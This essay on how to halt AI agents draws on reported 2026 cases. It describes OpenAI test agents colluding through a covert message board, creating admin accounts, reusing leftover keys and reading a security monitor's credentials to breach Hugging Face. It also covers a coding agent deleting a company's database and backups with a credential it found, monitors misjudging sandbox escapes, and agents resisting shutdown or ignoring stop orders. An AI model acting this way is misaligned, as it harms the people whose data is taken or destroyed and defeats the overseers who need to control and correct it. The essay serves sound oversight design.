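In July 2026, OpenAI had to halt its own agents more than once in the incident that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work separately in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they instead used a shared software package server as a message board, which let them pass on discoveries and continue one another's work.

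OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out what happened each time the company intervened:

| Date in July | What OpenAI did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests | Agents had a new message board by 8 July |
| 19 to 20 | Began stopping the tests, disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Other work with the same family of models |
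| 23 | Reported that all work with that family had stopped | One little-used version |
| 29 | Found that version and shut it down | Data that agents had copied from Hugging Face |

Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but could not remove behaviour that the agents' model had learned. The agents that created the new board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model.

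Changing the model did not end the harm either. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. A supervisor who stops an agent therefore needs to cancel its passwords and keys, close any accounts it created and remove anything it stored for others to find.

Stopping agents one at a time was impractical because there were so many. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent review by the research institute METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. Stopping one agent would also have left its discoveries on the board, where the others could use them.

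OpenAI also could not undo everything the agents had done by stopping them all. They had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Changing a stolen password prevents its further use but does not retrieve information that somebody has already copied.

### Nine seconds or two weeks

Stopping an agent prevents harm only if noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision all happen before the harm becomes permanent. An LLM agent may work for hours, but a single command can do most of the damage.

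In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* reports the founder's account that the agent was doing a routine task, hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting data. It did this with another credential it found elsewhere in the system. The deletion took nine seconds and included the database's backups.

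PocketOS restored a partial backup but still had significant gaps in its data when the Indian Express published its report. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that developers had almost no chance to step in. Even OpenAI's 35-second halt would have been too slow. Safeguards have to be in place before the agent acts, such as storing backups where it has no access or holding every deletion until somebody confirms it.

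| Case | Time available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | About 2 seconds between the loss of guidance and break-up | Nobody could have intervened |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | The deletion finished before anyone could step in |
| Knight Capital | Losses grew throughout | Trading stopped after about 45 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents | 14 days between an alert on 27 June and the first breach of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests more than three weeks after the alert |
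| A craft in the asteroid belt | Depends on the fault | A decision from Earth takes more than 40 minutes to obtain |

### Who should decide

In the OpenAI case, people had plenty of time to decide whether to stop the test. Staff found the message board after an alert on 27 June but judged that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. A faster switch would not have helped, because the people who could have used it did not have all the information.

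OpenAI has since given staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The alert itself should reach them within 30 minutes of the monitoring tools detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), for a total of about an hour. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so an hour would have been fast enough in that case, but it would have been too slow to help PocketOS.

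In the September case, staff took two and a half hours to stop a run, which showed that a rule of this kind also needs clear responsibility. OpenAI's plans include a system that ends a test if nobody answers an alert, and clearer rules on who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

Monitoring can also mislead the person making the decision. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its monitors had rated some of them as less severe than expected. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it requested was taken as evidence that the request had never left the isolated environment, when it had.

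A supervising agent can decide much faster than a person and may be the only option for a spacecraft that needs an answer within 40 minutes. It can weigh evidence that a simple rule would ignore, such as whether another messenger has room for the thirteenth worker. But it may share the blind spots of the agents it supervises, especially if it uses the same model. It also has to be out of their reach. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

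A default rule is faster still and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. The $2 million limit would have suited Knight, because orders have to stop within seconds and a disconnected router does no further harm. But a default rule destroyed Ariane 5. Designers have to work out in advance what state the stop will leave the system in and how often the rule will stop healthy agents.

The method of stopping an agent should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Researchers have found that some models resist being shut down. An agent can also keep going because of an ordinary failure to follow instructions. Futurism reported that an agent Meta's director of AI safety was trying out nearly emptied her inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. Cutting off its access to the mailbox would have stopped it whether or not it obeyed.

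It is probably best for a default rule to pause an agent at once, and for a person, or a supervising agent if no person can be reached, to decide whether to end it permanently. As with the sleeping spacecraft, a mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken permanent stop, but it still does some, particularly when it halts a lot of work. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that after the September case OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and abandoned training of the model involved. Training of the others resumed after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

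The decision to restart needs at least as much care as the decision to stop. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, after blocking the weaknesses its security staff knew about. But the staff had treated the incident mainly as a break-in on one server, and the agents' cooperation resumed the next day. Before a restart, somebody should have to show that the cause is gone, and a server running normally again is not enough evidence of that.
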